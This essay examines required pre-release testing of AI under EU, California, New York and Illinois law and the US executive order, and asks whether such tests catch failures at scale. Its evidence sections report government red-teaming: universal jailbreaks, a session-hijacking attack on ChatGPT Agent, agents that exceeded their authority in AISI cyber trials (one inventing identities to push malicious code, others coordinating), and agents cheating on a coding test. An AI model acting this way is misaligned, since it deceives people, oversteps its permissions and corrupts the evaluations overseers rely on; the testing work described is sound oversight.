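# Required testing of AI systems before release, and failures that appear only at scale

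## What the rules require and what a failure at scale is

Required testing means that a law or a regulator requires a firm to test a system before releasing or changing it. Makers of medical devices, aircraft and trading software have had to do this for years, but such requirements are newer for developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2024, the European Union and three US states have passed laws that variously require tests, published safety plans, outside audits and incident reports, and the US federal government has set up a program to examine some models before release.

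A test on a modest number of cases can expose a system that gives wrong answers to ordinary requests. It is much less clear that such a test can expose a failure at scale, which is a failure that is absent or harmless in a small trial but appears or becomes serious because of speed, volume, load or interaction. Whether the new duties catch such failures is an open question, and an important one for AI in particular. More than a billion people use AI, and many of them depend on the same few models. A developer who tries a new model on a hundred thousand prompts has seen a tiny share of what users will send on the first day. Models also work as agents that carry out tasks with many steps, place orders, change files and write to other agents, often with nobody watching each step.

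### Five kinds of failure at scale

The simplest kind of failure at scale is a rare fault that becomes almost certain to occur as use grows. If a fault occurs independently in a share *p* of uses, the chance that it occurs at least once in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. A medical chatbot that confuses two similar drug names once in ten million answers will almost surely get through a trial of 10,000 answers without making this mistake, but will make it about a hundred times a day if it answers a billion questions daily.

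Speed causes a different problem, because a small error can be repeated many times before anyone can stop it. The number of bad actions is roughly the rate at which the system acts times the delay before somebody stops it. Suppose a supermarket chain's AI purchasing agent places 250 orders a second and adds one unwanted crate to each. If a manager takes four minutes to notice and switch it off, the chain will have bought 60,000 surplus crates, compared with a few dozen if a human clerk had made the same mistake.

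A system is overloaded when demand exceeds what it, or the people and equipment behind it, can handle. Overload can cause kinds of behaviour that don't occur under normal load, because queues fill, requests expire and other programs resend them, adding to the load. An emergency-call assistant might sort callers well at 50 calls a minute but discard the calls that have waited longest when a flood brings 5,000 a minute.

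Systems that each work correctly can also fail when they interact. For example, a landlord's AI agent might reopen every repair request that lacks a signature, while a contractor's agent closes every reopened request as a duplicate. By morning, the two could have exchanged 90,000 messages without the boiler being repaired. Each agent would have done what its owner wanted, and testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

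In a common-cause failure, many systems fail at once because they share a design, a setting, a supplier or a trigger, even if they exchange nothing with each other. If forty banks build their fraud filters on one model, a faulty update from its supplier could make all forty refuse card payments from the same country on the same day. If only one bank had the fault, the disruption would be minor because its customers could use another card, but they couldn't if all forty had it.

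Some familiar problems fall outside these five kinds. Drift is the gradual loss of accuracy as the world comes to differ from the data used to build a system, and it harms a system with ten users as much as one with ten million. Misuse requires a person who intends harm. A plain bug, such as a form that rejects every hyphenated surname, can be found in the first competent test. The categories overlap somewhat, since a bug in a rarely used branch of a program behaves like a rare event, and an attacker who sends a million prompts is deliberately searching for rare events. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Repeated measurement deals with drift, access control with much misuse, and ordinary testing with plain bugs, but none of these is designed for failures that appear only at scale.

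### Tests, staged release and incident reports

Regulators and developers can choose from several instruments, which address different failures. A conformance test checks that a system communicates correctly with the platform it connects to and follows its rules. A payment agent, for example, might have to show that it sends amounts in the right format and stops when the bank's server rejects a transfer. Such a test can prevent some confusion between systems, but an agent that passes may still send unwise instructions in the correct format.

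A simulation test runs the system in an artificial copy of its environment, including past or invented periods of stress. How much the test can reveal depends on the copy. Recorded data do not respond to the system, so a replay of last year's traffic omits interaction unless the testers add other programs that react. A stress test puts the system under conditions more severe than normal, such as twice the usual message volume, and is well suited to detecting overload. A system-wide test runs many firms or systems through the same scenario together, so that their reactions affect one another.

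In a staged release, the developer does part of the testing in real use, giving a new version a small share of the traffic and increasing that share if nothing goes wrong. For a service with a billion uses a day, one per cent is ten million, far more than most laboratory tests could supply. The chatbot that confuses two drugs would make its mistake about once a day at that share, but somebody would have to recognise it. Failures that depend on total load may remain hidden until the last stage, because one per cent of the traffic does not strain the servers.

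An incident report notifies an authority of a failure, and a firm must send it within a set time. Because it comes after the failure, it can at best prevent the next one. Some critics of required tests prefer run-time limits, which block or stop a running system when it crosses a set bound, whatever the cause.

Legislators can attach duties to these instruments in two ways. They can prescribe a test, and perhaps also its conditions and pass mark. European trading rules, for example, oblige firms to try their systems at twice a recent peak of messages. A prescribed test sets a common minimum, though it may be the wrong test. Legislators can also require a firm to write its own plan, publish it and keep to it. Such a plan can follow the technology more closely, but the firm decides what goes into it. AI law as of December 2026 contains both approaches, and in the United States published plans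 are much more common than prescribed tests.

### The European duty to test

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to prescribing tests. Its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, education, biometrics and access to essential services, as well as AI inside products like machinery and medical devices. Under Article 9, the provider (the Act's term for the developer) must test a high-risk system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance, before the system goes on the market or into service. The provider must then complete a conformity assessment, which is much broader than a conformance test because it must show that the system meets the Act's requirements as a whole. For most stand-alone systems, the provider does the assessment itself. An outside body takes part for some biometric systems and for many products that already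 needed outside certification.

Article 15 of the Act comes closest to addressing failures at scale. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. This provides a legal basis for testing interaction. But the article does not specify a number of systems, a load or a scenario, so the Act requires a test while leaving most of its content to technical standards and the provider's judgement.

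These duties also do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, delayed them for high-risk systems (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. Many providers already test their systems, but the Act's high-risk chapter does not require them to do so until then.

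General-purpose AI models, the kind behind the large chatbots, come under separate provisions, which have applied to new models since August 2025. If such a model carries "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the provider must evaluate it with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which the Act expressly defines to include harm that spreads at scale through the firms and products that build on a model. That wording could cover a common-cause failure. The AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, was due to take up its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026, a date that the omnibus left in place, according to the legal news site ComplexDiscovery.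 The law does not explicitly require providers to evaluate a model at the volume it will handle in use, or alongside the other agents it will encounter.

### The American duty to publish a plan

California was the first US state to pass a law of this kind for the most advanced models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in effect since 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten matters. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures the developer takes when a model reaches those thresholds, the use of outside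 assessors, the security of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the risks of using a model inside the company.

None of the ten items names a test, a sample size or a pass mark. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, states that the bill prescribes no particular standards and that developers have only to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Even the item on outside assessors requires only a description of the developer's approach. These light requirements were a political choice. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the successor to a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to the committee's analysis, legislators also weakened SB 53 itself. They dropped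 independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and the law also forbids materially false statements about the framework and about catastrophic risk. If a developer promises in its framework to stress test every new model, the stress test therefore becomes close to a legal requirement. The developer can withdraw the promise if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. The penalty also gives developers a reason to promise less, since a framework with fewer commitments is harder to violate. The ten compulsory topics and the prospect of public criticism counter that incentive, but after less than a year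 it is hard to judge how strongly.

New York's law follows the same model and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law covers the same ten topics as California's, but the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California's law requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The New York wording may give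 a regulator somewhat more to enforce.

New York now bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement must identify the company, its addresses, its principal owners and three contacts. It does not have to include test results, so a developer could file a complete statement for a model that nobody had tested.

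In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to legislate. Its law requires an annual independent audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues described in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) as a significant step further than the other states had gone. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement has drawn most of the attention, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents it as a move from transparency to verification. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and the audit become compulsory a year later.

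The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes respectable safeguards for the audit. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, payment may not depend on the findings, and the auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it.

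The auditor, though, verifies compliance with the section of the Act on frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor's report must cover whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and how good its internal controls are. The Act doesn't require the auditor to run the model. An auditor could confirm that a developer performed every test in its framework without having to ask whether any of those tests resembled a full day's traffic. The word "verification" could therefore mislead readers into thinking that the auditor has checked the model as well as the company's conduct.

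### Early access for the US government

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available under voluntary agreements to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for evaluation before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that argues for building on this practice.

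On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which created a second channel. It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before their planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps select. Under the order's terms, this part does not authorize compulsory licensing or clearance.

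How voluntary the arrangement is in practice remains disputed. In June the government used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw a model already in use. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that this decision rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold. The administration also reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. Outsiders have little to check that conclusion against, because the White House finalized the framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions*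 (2026) still listed the range of models covered as unknown.

The dispute matters less for failures at scale than it might seem, because the order tells agencies to measure only cyber capability, meaning what a model can do when someone sets it to work on computer systems. A model may fail under load or run without trouble for years, whatever its score on such a benchmark. The agencies may be testing for more than the order mentions, but the secrecy makes it impossible to know.

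### Which events trigger a duty

| Rule | What the developer must do | Triggering event | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Test against metrics fixed in advance; complete a conformity assessment | Placing on the market or putting into service, own use included | 2 December 2027 (stand-alone); 2 August 2028 (inside products) |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, with adversarial testing | Placing on the EU market | August 2025; full enforcement from August 2026 |
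| California SB 53 | Publish and follow its own framework; publish summaries of risk assessments | Release to third parties; quarterly summaries for internal use | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | As in California; development alone triggers the disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus an annual audit | As in California; the audit recurs every year | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
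| US Executive Order 14409 | Nothing compulsory; may offer early access | Planned release to trusted partners | Framework final since August 2026, unpublished |

In all three states, the requirements apply mainly when a developer deploys a model, which the laws define as making it available to a third party. The developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, and a large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. The report may therefore appear on the day of release, too late for outsiders to object to a weak test. Fewer requirements apply to internal use. The developer's framework must cover the decision to use a model extensively in-house, and the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of the resulting risk, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential in California. Yet a developer that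 sets thousands of agents to work on its own code has already created the conditions for most failures at scale, even without customers.

The state laws do not address growth in use. A model might serve ten thousand people in March and a hundred million in September without any new deployment in the legal sense. The developer owes no new transparency report unless it changes the model enough to create what the statutes call a "substantially modified version." Under all three laws, the developer's own framework describes how it decides whether a change is that large. The yearly review of the framework is the only scheduled occasion for noticing that the scale has changed. European law does better here because the Commission may consider the number of users when it decides whether a model carries systemic risk.

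The three state laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes most of the failures described above. The harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and must arise from a single incident. In that incident, the model must help to make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. This definition could cover a swarm of agents that breaks into a power company, but not the overloaded emergency line or the chatbot that confuses two drugs. Even if the chatbot killed hundreds of people over a year, each death would be a separate incident and none would involve the listed conduct. A developer may still assess such failures and describe the tests in its framework, but the statutes do not require it to. All three legislatures modelled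 their property threshold on the same template, and the California and New York laws expressly exclude any loss in the value of equity. Under those two laws, shareholders' losses in a stock-market crash caused by interacting AI agents would not count towards the $1 billion.

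## The case for requiring tests before release

Hardly anyone disputes that developers should test their systems. The dispute is over whether the law should make them do so. Supporters of a legal duty rely on some combination of four premises:

1. Many large failures of automated systems have ordinary causes that a competent test would have found.
2. Firms left alone test too little, because outsiders bear part of the loss when a system fails.
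3. Harm done at machine speed cannot be undone, so finding the fault afterwards is too late.
4. A duty to test creates methods, records and comparable evidence that would not otherwise exist.

Few supporters make the whole argument. Securities regulators mostly stress ordinary faults, advocates of drug-style approval stress irreversible harm, and the senators behind a 2025 US bill stress the lack of evidence.

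### Ordinary causes

The standard example is the US brokerage Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a technician failed to install new code on one of eight servers. Regulators have since insisted on tests even where firms have other defences. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten trading firms, all of which had adequate pre-trade controls (automatic limits that can block an order before it reaches the market). The regulator still wanted algorithms "tested appropriately before deployment", so that they would not contribute to disorderly trading and would keep working in stressed markets. This makes sense because a cap on order size does not stop an algorithm from sending many small orders at the wrong moment.

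For AI models, the best evidence comes from two government bodies that test models by agreement with the developers, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Much of their published work concerns jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request, in every system it had tested. In one system, an expert found it in ten minutes using a weakness that was already public. In another, released six months later, it took more than seven hours and a new method. The ten-minute case fits the premise well, because any competent tester would have tried the public weakness first.

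The developers' accounts describe similar faults. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI gave the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. This work ran from May 2025 through the release of two products that summer. Some of the weaknesses were configuration faults that let harmful material through without alerting the moderation system, and OpenAI corrected them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers found several ways past the filters that screen conversations with its models, some before deployment and some after. Anthropic patched some of these and redesigned its safeguards in response to another.

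One tester with one account can exploit any of these weaknesses, so they would appear in a small test, not only at scale. The tests were still difficult. The testers had internal documents, versions of the models without safeguards and, at OpenAI, exemption from the system that bans suspicious accounts. Without that access, an ordinary audit might have missed most of what they found.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, is harder to classify. CAISI had early access, but it found two security flaws while testing the released product. At first it thought attackers could not exploit them, but it then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack could take over the user's session about half the time. The failure did depend on interaction, but only between parts of one product. More volume would not have helped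 CAISI find it sooner, because an attack that succeeds half the time shows up within a few attempts.

AISI also took part in an exercise with a security firm that identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that the exercise involved 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, or about one success in 29 attempts. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, a test of only 100 attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success. The average may hide much rarer weaknesses, but a small test would also have shown that the models were easy to break.

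AISI made the finding that comes closest to a failure at scale by accident. In late July 2026, it ran 122 trials of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, with access to the real internet. Agents took unauthorised actions in ten of the trials, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The attempt failed, and AISI identified no real-world harm.

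Unauthorised action in one trial out of twelve is also common enough that thirty trials would probably have revealed it. But the Chinese business reporter 吕 (2026) writes in *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控* that the agents under evaluation also cooperated with one another. One left a public message offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its account. A test of a single agent could not have shown cooperation, so this part of the finding does count as interaction between systems. AISI had switched off some of the developers' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it cautioned that the conditions did not match public use.

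The published record is also incomplete. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent agency, NIST. The announcement describes no individual findings, so CAISI may know of failures at scale that it has not made public.

### Losses that fall on others

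The premise that firms test too little rests on a standard economic argument that they bear only part of the loss from a failure. Suppose a test costs *c* and lowers the probability of a failure by *d*, and the failure would cause a total loss *L*, of which the firm bears a share *s*. The test is worthwhile for society if *c* < *dL*, but it pays for the firm only if *c* < *sdL*. A firm that looks only at its own costs will skip every test that costs between *sdL* and *dL*. For example, a $2 million test that cuts the chance of a $100 million failure by five percentage points is worth $5 million to society. If the firm would bear a fifth of the loss, the test is worth only $1 million to the firm, so the firm will not run it.

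The gap should be especially wide for some failures at scale. When two firms' agents trigger harmful behavior in each other, or when forty banks lose their fraud filters on the same day, most of the loss falls on people who had no say in the testing. Liability and reputational damage raise *s*, but neither works well when it is hard to tell whose system was at fault. However, Knight Capital bore most of its own loss and still failed to prevent it, so some missing tests are due to carelessness rather than poor incentives.

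Direct evidence on AI developers is mixed. AISI found that the strength of a model's safeguards depended mostly on how much effort and money went into them. General capability explained less than a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. A more capable model therefore doesn't automatically have stronger safeguards, and someone has to decide to invest in them. This is consistent with developers investing too little, but does not establish it. There is also evidence that developers sometimes restrain themselves. By October 2026 OpenAI had shelved its newest model because its own tests raised doubts about whether the model would follow instructions and respect limits on its permissions, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026).

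A stronger argument for a duty to test is that voluntary testing can easily lapse. On 8 July 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI was already receiving recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that two months later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had done so. Later that month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. Models withheld from AISI may still be tested, since developers run their own tests and also work with CAISI, but the British government had no legal means of requiring the companies to submit them.

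*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 article from the Council on Foreign Relations, points out the same weakness: developers grant access at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. Under those terms, an evaluator can examine only what the developer chooses to show. The article's authors include former AI chiefs of the National Security Agency and the US standards institute.

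### Irreversible harm and the comparison with drugs

The premise about irreversible harm is close to literally true for open-weight models. Anyone can download one and run it on their own machines, so the developer cannot patch the copies already in circulation, as AISI notes. Testing can lead to fixes in those copies only if it happens before release.

The premise is weaker for models that run on the developer's own servers. OpenAI fixed the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent after release, within one business day. But at high volume, the medical chatbot that confuses two drug names would still do so about a hundred times before such a fix arrived. Testing before release also gives the developer more options. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that later testers of Mythos 5.1 could still find problems, but too late for Anthropic to change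 the safeguards before launch. Narayan had earlier described AISI's purpose as understanding AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact", in UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025).

The best-known proposal built on this premise is an approval system like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called for one in October 2026, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. Hinton argued on a podcast that a company has to convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, which takes work costing around a billion dollars. 凤凰网 reports that he wants at least as much from AI companies. Under such a system, a developer would have to show that its product is safe before selling it, rather than a regulator having to show that it is dangerous.

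Heads of leading AI companies have proposed milder and stricter versions of required testing. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body to which developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Passing its assessment would become compulsory once the assessment had proved "effective and robust". The body would be based on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees US stockbrokers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency more like the aviation regulator, with the power to block releases from the day the agency starts work, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The Trump administration was also considering an independent regulator in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

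The comparison with drugs is a good argument about who should carry the burden of proof, but a weaker one about what a test can find. A drug trial is informative largely because the drug stays the same and one patient's dose rarely changes how the drug affects another patient. Antibiotics are an exception, because they breed resistance as more people take them. Such interactions are much more typical of AI agents, since one agent's behaviour can depend on how many others are running and what they are doing. AI products also change after approval. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that one-time certification fails for systems that change between measurements, and that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. A regulator would also have to decide what it was approving, because, as eWeek observes about the British debate, testing the underlying model is different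 from testing an agent with tools, passwords and network access.

### Evidence that only testing produces

A US bill states the premise about evidence most clearly. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. In a press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), they said that the risks of AI were growing "unchecked and underreported". The bill would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for models above the computing threshold in California's law. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying would have to pay at least $1 million a day.

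The bill sets no passing standard. A developer that took part could receive a damning report and release the model immediately. A drug law would be expected to set such a standard, but this bill's stated purpose is to give Congress "empirical data" for later decisions. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, possibly with licensing. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from AI, welcomed the bill in its post *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) as a domestic foundation for governance and for tracking a fast-changing field.

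Government testing has already produced some of the benefits that the sponsors hope for. AISI's comparison of the ten-minute and seven-hour jailbreaks is useful because one team attacked both systems for the same purpose. According to Beaumont, governments, companies and academics now use the institute's free testing software. Testers have also learned to distrust their own results. NIST reports that CAISI used a tool for reading agents' logs and caught some agents cheating on a programming test by looking up the published fixes. A developer who saw only the scores would have overestimated the agents' skill. This kind of cheating shows up in small tests if someone reads the logs.

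The accident of July 2026 also led to new tests. AISI built simulations of the kind of attack that its agents had attempted, so that testers could measure this behavior and compare models. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

But all of this evidence came from voluntary cooperation, so it does not show that a legal duty is needed to produce useful evidence. OpenAI argues that continuing collaboration can yield more than one-off evaluations before release. A legal duty could secure access when a developer would prefer to refuse, and it could make coverage more even. But it could also encourage developers to supply only the minimum. The public would gain comparable evidence only if the results were published, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill provides for classified testing.

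### What the argument still has to prove

Even if all four premises are true, a required test could still miss failures that appear only at scale. The government findings make a good case for skilled outside testers, but nearly all of these findings concern weaknesses that one determined attacker could exploit. The UK government cautioned in its announcement of AISI's 2025 results, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute*, that these were "controlled tests, not real-world use".

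To justify required testing as a remedy for failures at scale, supporters must also show that tests can detect all five kinds. Finding rare faults takes either an enormous number of trials or a good way of choosing them, such as deployment simulation, which replays earlier real conversations through an unreleased model. For errors that speed multiplies, a test has to measure how much damage accumulates before somebody stops the system. Overload failures require stress tests, and interaction failures require simulations in which other systems react. Common-cause failures may be the hardest to test for, because a firm can examine its own system thoroughly without knowing how many others depend on the same supplier.

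## The case for relying on limits and flexible rules instead

Critics of required testing make two different arguments. Some engineers and social scientists hold that safety is a property of the whole system in use, so it must come mainly from controls on the running system. Some regulators and companies hold that tests written into law quickly become outdated, cost too much and give false assurance. These arguments can conflict, because anyone persuaded that running systems need limits may want the law to impose them in detail. In the main American dispute over automated trading, supporters of flexible rules defeated a detailed list of required limits.

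### Safety as a property of the whole system

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the most pessimistic account in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of a study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow classified systems by two features. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly and with so little slack that nobody can intervene. In a system with both features, two or three small failures can combine and spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called this a "normal accident" because it results from the system's structure, even if it happens rarely.

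Testing does little against such accidents, because testers have to think of a combination of failures before they can test it. A plant with 100 components has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 possible triples. Perrow also doubted that extra safety devices would help, since each one adds parts and connections. He preferred to simplify systems and loosen their coupling, and he would have given up nuclear power. Other researchers replied that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and hazardous yet have few accidents. The theory also lacks a scale for measuring complexity, which makes it hard to say in advance which systems it applies to.

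Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is less fatalistic. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as an emergent property: it arises from how the parts of a system work together, so nobody can find it by examining a single part. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs and the software each behaved as specified, but the software mistook the jolt of the legs unfolding for touchdown and shut off the engines too early.

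In Leveson's method, engineers start from the accidents they want to prevent and derive constraints that the system must never break, such as "the train doors must not open between stations". They then ask what enforces each constraint while the system runs. Whatever enforces it needs an accurate picture of the system's state and enough time to act. According to Leveson, many accidents happen because that picture is wrong. She objects to leaving safety until the testing stage, when the design is already hard to change, but she doesn't dismiss testing.

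The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they point out that a model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, because the difference lies in the link the sender adds later. They would therefore put most defences against misuse outside the model, such as in email filters, and have outside testers probe models mainly to give early warning to the people who run those defences. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) extends this into a general policy of resilience, which means preparing to absorb and recover from harms that nobody has predicted. These preparations are useful even if the predictions turn out wrong. However, resilience requires that the first serious failure be survivable, which supporters of testing before release doubt. Some dangers also lie in the model itself,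 such as a tendency to deceive people while pursuing a task, and a test may reveal those before release.

### How a limit works

Trading firms have the most developed set of run-time limits. The European Securities and Markets Authority's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains the five pre-trade controls that EU rules require. These are the first five rows of this table.

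| Limit | What sets it off | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | An order priced too far from a reference price | Many orders at acceptable prices |
| Maximum order value | An order worth too much money | Many small orders |
| Maximum order volume | An order for too many shares or contracts | Many small orders |
| Message limit | Too many orders, changes and cancellations in a given time | A few very large orders |
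| Repeated-execution throttle | A strategy that has run a set number of times | One very large order |
| Kill function | A person or a monitoring system decides to cancel orders and stop trading | A fault that nobody notices |
| Circuit breaker | A large move in the price of a security or a whole market | Harm that does not move the price |

A limit may be a soft block, which warns traders but lets them override it, or a hard block, which they cannot override on their own authority. Changing a hard block requires a review involving the firm's risk and compliance staff. ESMA also expects traders not to get around a hard block by slicing a large order into small ones. Firms must apply their caps to the original order, each slice and the running total of the slices, because a program caught in a loop can send thousands of slices that each look harmless.

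Suppose a trading program has a fault that nobody has found. It buys 1,000 shares of a $20 stock, fails to record the purchase and buys again, 50 times a second. A price collar of 5% stops it from paying more than $21, so if the price later returns to $20, the firm loses at most $1,000 on each order. A cap of $50,000 on order value would not block any of these orders, because each is worth only about $20,000. If a trader takes four minutes to notice, the program sends 12,000 orders and loses up to $12 million. A throttle that stops the strategy after 100 purchases would act within two seconds and limit the loss to $100,000.

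If a system acts *r* times a second, each bad action costs at most *k*, and somebody stops it after *t* seconds, the loss is at most *rtk*. A cap of *N* actions lowers this bound to *Nk* if *N* is smaller than *rt*. The new bound doesn't depend on the cause of the fault or on how soon anyone notices. Knight Capital had no effective cap of this kind in 2012.

This calculation covers only one firm. If forty firms ran the same faulty program, they could buy 4 million shares in two seconds while each stayed within its own limit. Circuit breakers partly address this problem because they respond to the price that everyone's orders produce together. A five-second pause in futures trading ended the "flash crash" of May 2010, and US exchanges then introduced pauses for individual stocks.

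The present system of price bands for individual stocks, called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), started in 2013. The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), written by the committee of exchanges that runs it, describes how the bands work. If a large company's stock has averaged $25 over the past five minutes, it can trade only within 5% of that price, from $23.75 to $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, a 15-second countdown begins. Trading pauses for five minutes unless somebody accepts or cancels the offer in that time. In 2025 there were 97,195 countdowns, but only about one in nine led to a pause. Separate circuit breakers stop the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index of large companies falls 7%, and again at 13%, and close it for the day at 20%.

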